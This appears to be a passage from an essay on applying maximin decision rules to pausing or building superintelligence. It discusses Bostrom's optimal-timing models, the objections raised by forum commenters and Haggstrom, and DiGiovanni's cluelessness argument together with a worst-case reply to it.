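Pausing scored −100 in the first table because of one terrible life. Whether someone's present suffering should count against a pause in this way depends on what building would do for them. Suppose a sick woman's lifetime welfare is now −60 and would fall to −100 under a pause. A safe superintelligence would cure her and raise her total to −20. A lethal one would kill her tonight, leaving it at −60. If nobody else is worse off, building scores −60 and pausing scores −100, so individual maximin favours building. But if a man will die next week at −120, before any new technology can reach him, both options score −120 and her illness doesn't affect the ranking.

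Catastrophe maximin counts the woman's suffering only as part of a total. Under this rule, present suffering makes the worst case of pausing bad only if that suffering outweighs everything good, which is more plausible if the total includes wild and farmed animals.

Digital minds could change the verdicts more easily. Suppose a lethal AI would also create seven digital minds at −150 each. The worst-off individual after building would then be at −150, and the lowest total would be −1,050. Both rules would favour pausing in both tables. (If the pause only postponed building, though, the same minds might appear later and the options could tie.)

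The verdicts also depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Average welfare in A is +49.85, but this figure hides the worst-off person, whose welfare matters most to individual maximin. Merging states can also hide a bad outcome. If G and B are equally likely after a pause, we might merge them into a single "ordinary future" with an average total of 4,500. In the second table, catastrophe maximin would then favour pausing. If we separate G from B, the lowest total after a pause is −1,000, and the rule favours building.

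Splitting a state like this can lower an option's minimum but never raise it, so people who study one option much more closely than the other are likely to make that option look worse. The tie-break has a similar weakness. If we divide H into "permanent tyranny" and "permanent war" after a pause but leave it as one state after building, the second-worst outcome of pausing is also H, and the tie-break favours building.

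### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) puts numbers on a very similar choice, though he uses neither maximin rule. He asks when launching superintelligence would give the best lives in expectation, counting only people alive now. He leaves questions about future generations to other work and sets digital minds aside. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

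In his simplest model, people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence. If it made rejuvenation possible, everyone's death rate might fall to that of healthy people in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year, for a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. Let $x$ be the probability that launching kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40,$$

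that is, when $x$ is below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

This model compares launching now with never launching. In a second model, safety research gradually reduces the risk, but people continue to die in the meantime. Let $m_0$ be the annual death rate before launch, 1/40, and $m_1$ the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. If the risk is $p_0$ today and falls at a continuous rate $r$, life expectancy is highest after a wait of

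$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

or with no wait if this is negative. For example, if the risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year, the best wait is about nine years. The risk at launch would still be 32%. Life expectancy would be about 774 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

Bostrom also considers other factors, such as giving less weight to distant years and valuing each extra year less than the one before. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study a finished system. In many versions of the model, the best choice is therefore to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

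A follower of catastrophe maximin could not accept this compromise. Safety research never brings the risk in the model to zero, so extinction remains the worst outcome at every launch date. If we score outcomes by the total years that existing people have left, a failed launch tonight scores zero. A failed launch in nine years scores about eight years per person, since some people will have died before then. A later date always scores higher, so the rule favours putting off the launch forever. (Bostrom worries about a similar problem for people who care far more about the immediate future than about later years: whenever the launch date arrives, they may decide to wait a little longer.)

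### Extra weight for the worse-off

Bostrom argues that prioritarianism favours an earlier launch than his models do, but he makes the argument only in words, and none of his formal models includes prioritarian weights. People who are poor, sick or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. People who are old or seriously ill are also less able to wait for the risk to fall. The case is stronger because poorer people can on average expect to die sooner than richer people, even though poor countries have younger populations.

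Much depends on how length of life affects who counts as worse off. Bostrom considers four possibilities:

- **Years remaining.** Old people are worse off, and they benefit from an early launch, so extra weight for them favours launching sooner.
- **Years already lived.** Young people are worse off, which favours waiting. Bostrom rejects this measure. If a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without a treatment, and at 50 with it, he doubts that the younger one has a stronger claim to the only dose.
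- **Total years.** In rich countries, younger people can expect longer lives in total because of medical progress, so this measure also favours launching sooner. The effect in poor countries is unclear.
- **A full cup.** Dying before about seventy is bad, but living much longer adds little. This favours a considerably longer wait, because a failed launch could deprive young people of a full life and a successful one would add less of value. Bostrom thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it.

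Bostrom's argument gives extra weight to some people's *prospects*, whereas individual maximin, as used in the decision tables, is applied to how each life actually turns out. Suppose a woman of 80 has two years left to live and a boy of 10 has 70. A launch would have an even chance of killing both immediately or giving each another 1,400 years.

| Option | Woman's expected total years | Boy's expected total years | Shortest life in any state |
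|---|---|---|---|
| No launch | 82 | 80 | **80** |
| Launch | 780 | **710** | 10 |

If we compare people's expectations and favour the person with the lower one, we should launch, since 710 is more than 80. If we instead judge each choice by the shortest life in its worst state, we should not launch, because the boy might die at 10. A strong concern for the worse-off can therefore support either choice, depending on whether we apply it before or after the uncertainty resolves.

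Prioritarians face a milder version of the same question. Suppose they value a person's remaining years by the square root of their number, so that each extra year counts for less. If everyone has 40 years left, or 1,400 after a successful launch, the highest tolerable risk is 83%, down from 97% when every year counts equally. In Bostrom's models, the best wait is longer when extra years have diminishing value to the person who lives them. He reasonably treats that as separate from giving priority to the worse-off, but priority applied to completed lives has the same mathematical effect on a risk everyone shares. He doesn't calculate whether such priority would shorten the wait overall.

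### Objections to Bostrom's argument

Several commenters on the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted to the forum LessWrong object that it leaves out fates worse than death. One thinks narrowly failed attempts to make AI safe are especially likely to lead to such fates, because powerful people might make the AI obey them and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another replies that nobody would need human servants once machines were better at everything. A third answers that some people enjoy dominating others whether or not it is profitable.

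Under both maximin rules, this dispute matters more than the exact risk of extinction. If servitude is a realistic result of building, H belongs in the table. If a pause could rule H out, total maximin favours pausing in both original tables. Individual maximin favours pausing in the second but ties in the first, where someone is at −100 with or without a pause.

Yet Bostrom also lists fourteen ways in which a pause could backfire. Development might move to less scrupulous actors or secret military projects, or enforcement might require a control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. So H may be a possible outcome of both building and pausing. He finds a pause more attractive when a leading developer uses up its lead over its competitors, because this needs no such apparatus and ends when somebody catches up. An international ban would carry a greater risk of becoming permanent.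 The worst case of pausing therefore depends on the kind of pause.

Another commenter asks why every model assumes that everyone gets a longer life. Individual maximin supports launching only under that assumption, because if the worst-off person never receives the treatments, longer lives for everyone else don't improve the score.

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk of extinction could also stand for the expected fraction of people killed. In a related objection to this footnote, a commenter asks us to imagine killing 97% of humanity to give the other 3% another 1,400 years. Suppose there are 1,000 people with 40 years left each.

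| Option | Expected years per person | Fewest years left to anyone in the worst state | Total years left in the worst state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody launches | 40 | **40** | 40,000 |
| 97% chance that everyone dies | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 970 random people die for certain | 42 | 0 | **42,000** |

Life expectancy is the same under the last two options. Individual maximin ranks not launching above both. Catastrophe maximin rules out the gamble but selects the certain killing of 970 people, because the 30 survivors have 42,000 years of life between them. To avoid this result, it has to be combined with a separate rule about rights, as individual maximin did in the case of the ruler's weapon.

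Many of the comments are about whose interests count. Critics point out that existing people want long, pleasant lives for themselves, but also want their children to be happy and humanity to continue. One commenter tests how much this matters by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, this fairly modest concern for the future extends the recommended wait from about nine years to 22 and cuts the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

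In his replies to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom accepts that people have such preferences. He thinks a concern only for existing people may be one part of a more plausible view, and that its implications are worth working out, but he doesn't claim it is the correct view. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that this lets Bostrom distance himself from reckless conclusions, and says that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first.

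Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Consent is a different standard from either maximin rule, because a majority might refuse a launch that could save the worst-off person, or accept one that could leave a minority in agony.

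### DiGiovanni's argument and a worst-case reply

Bostrom's models assume that we can put a number on the risk. In 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that someone who cares impartially about all consequences, however distant, has no justified reason to prefer pausing AI to continuing, or the reverse. He reasoned that, besides being uncertain about the futures we can imagine, we have never thought of many important consequences and understand others only vaguely.

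A pause would give safety researchers and governments more time. But reckless developers might ignore it, and responsible ones might accumulate unreleased work and deploy it all at once when the pause ended. DiGiovanni thinks any exact weighting of these considerations would be arbitrary, so he uses a range of expected values. Suppose pausing is anywhere from 20 units worse than continuing to 30 units better, depending on which reasonable weighting is used. Then neither option is better, but they are not equally good either. If they were equally good, a one-unit bonus would make pausing better. Here, the bonus would only shift the range to between 19 units worse and 31 units better, so neither option would be better even then.

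*Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument, explains that this conclusion applies only to impartial altruism and other very far-reaching values. Norms such as honesty and compassion can still guide what we do.

*From Cluelessness to Clarity*, a 2026 reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes comparing the worst case of each option instead. It describes DiGiovanni as requiring one option to do better in every scenario. His actual standard is less strict, since an option can do worse in some scenarios and still have a higher expected value under every reasonable weighting. The proposal is still worth considering, because a lack of reliable probabilities is one of Sunstein's conditions for using maximin.

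The reply recommends judging worst cases by their severity rather than their number, partly because people can describe one scenario as several. For example, a patient who takes a medicine might face a long, painful and expensive hospital stay, while one who refuses it might die. Taking the medicine has more bad effects but a better worst case. This is good advice, and it prevents the ranking from changing just because someone has split one bad outcome into several. It doesn't help when a closer look reveals an outcome worse than any on the list.

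The method ends in a tie when applied to AI. Without a pause, developers might deploy a *misaligned* system, one whose goals conflict with ours, before anyone notices the problem. With a pause, reckless developers might do the same, and the sudden release of accumulated work would leave little time to respond. The reply treats these worst cases as equally severe, then compares how far practical measures could improve each. Developers could test, monitor and release systems in stages if work continued, while a pause would allow time for agreements and better safety tools. The reply does not conclude which set of measures would help more.

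The tie depends on the broad description "a misaligned system in use". This could mean painless extinction, which scores zero under both rules, or a world like H, which scores far below zero. The reply's question is which worst case is less bad "for the people in general", which could be measured by the worst-off person or by the total. If continuing could lead only to E, while a pause could lead to one person at −100 and excellent lives for everyone else, the worst-off-person rule would favor continuing and the total rule would favor pausing.

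The worst-case method also fails to avoid the problem of consequences that nobody has imagined. The reply includes the concession that we can compare only the worst cases we have thought of. Discovering another very improbable outcome may barely change an expected value, but if that outcome is the worst so far, it becomes the new minimum. We could add an unknown catastrophe to both options, but if we have no idea which option's catastrophe would be worse, we can't say which option has the better worst case, or even that they tie.
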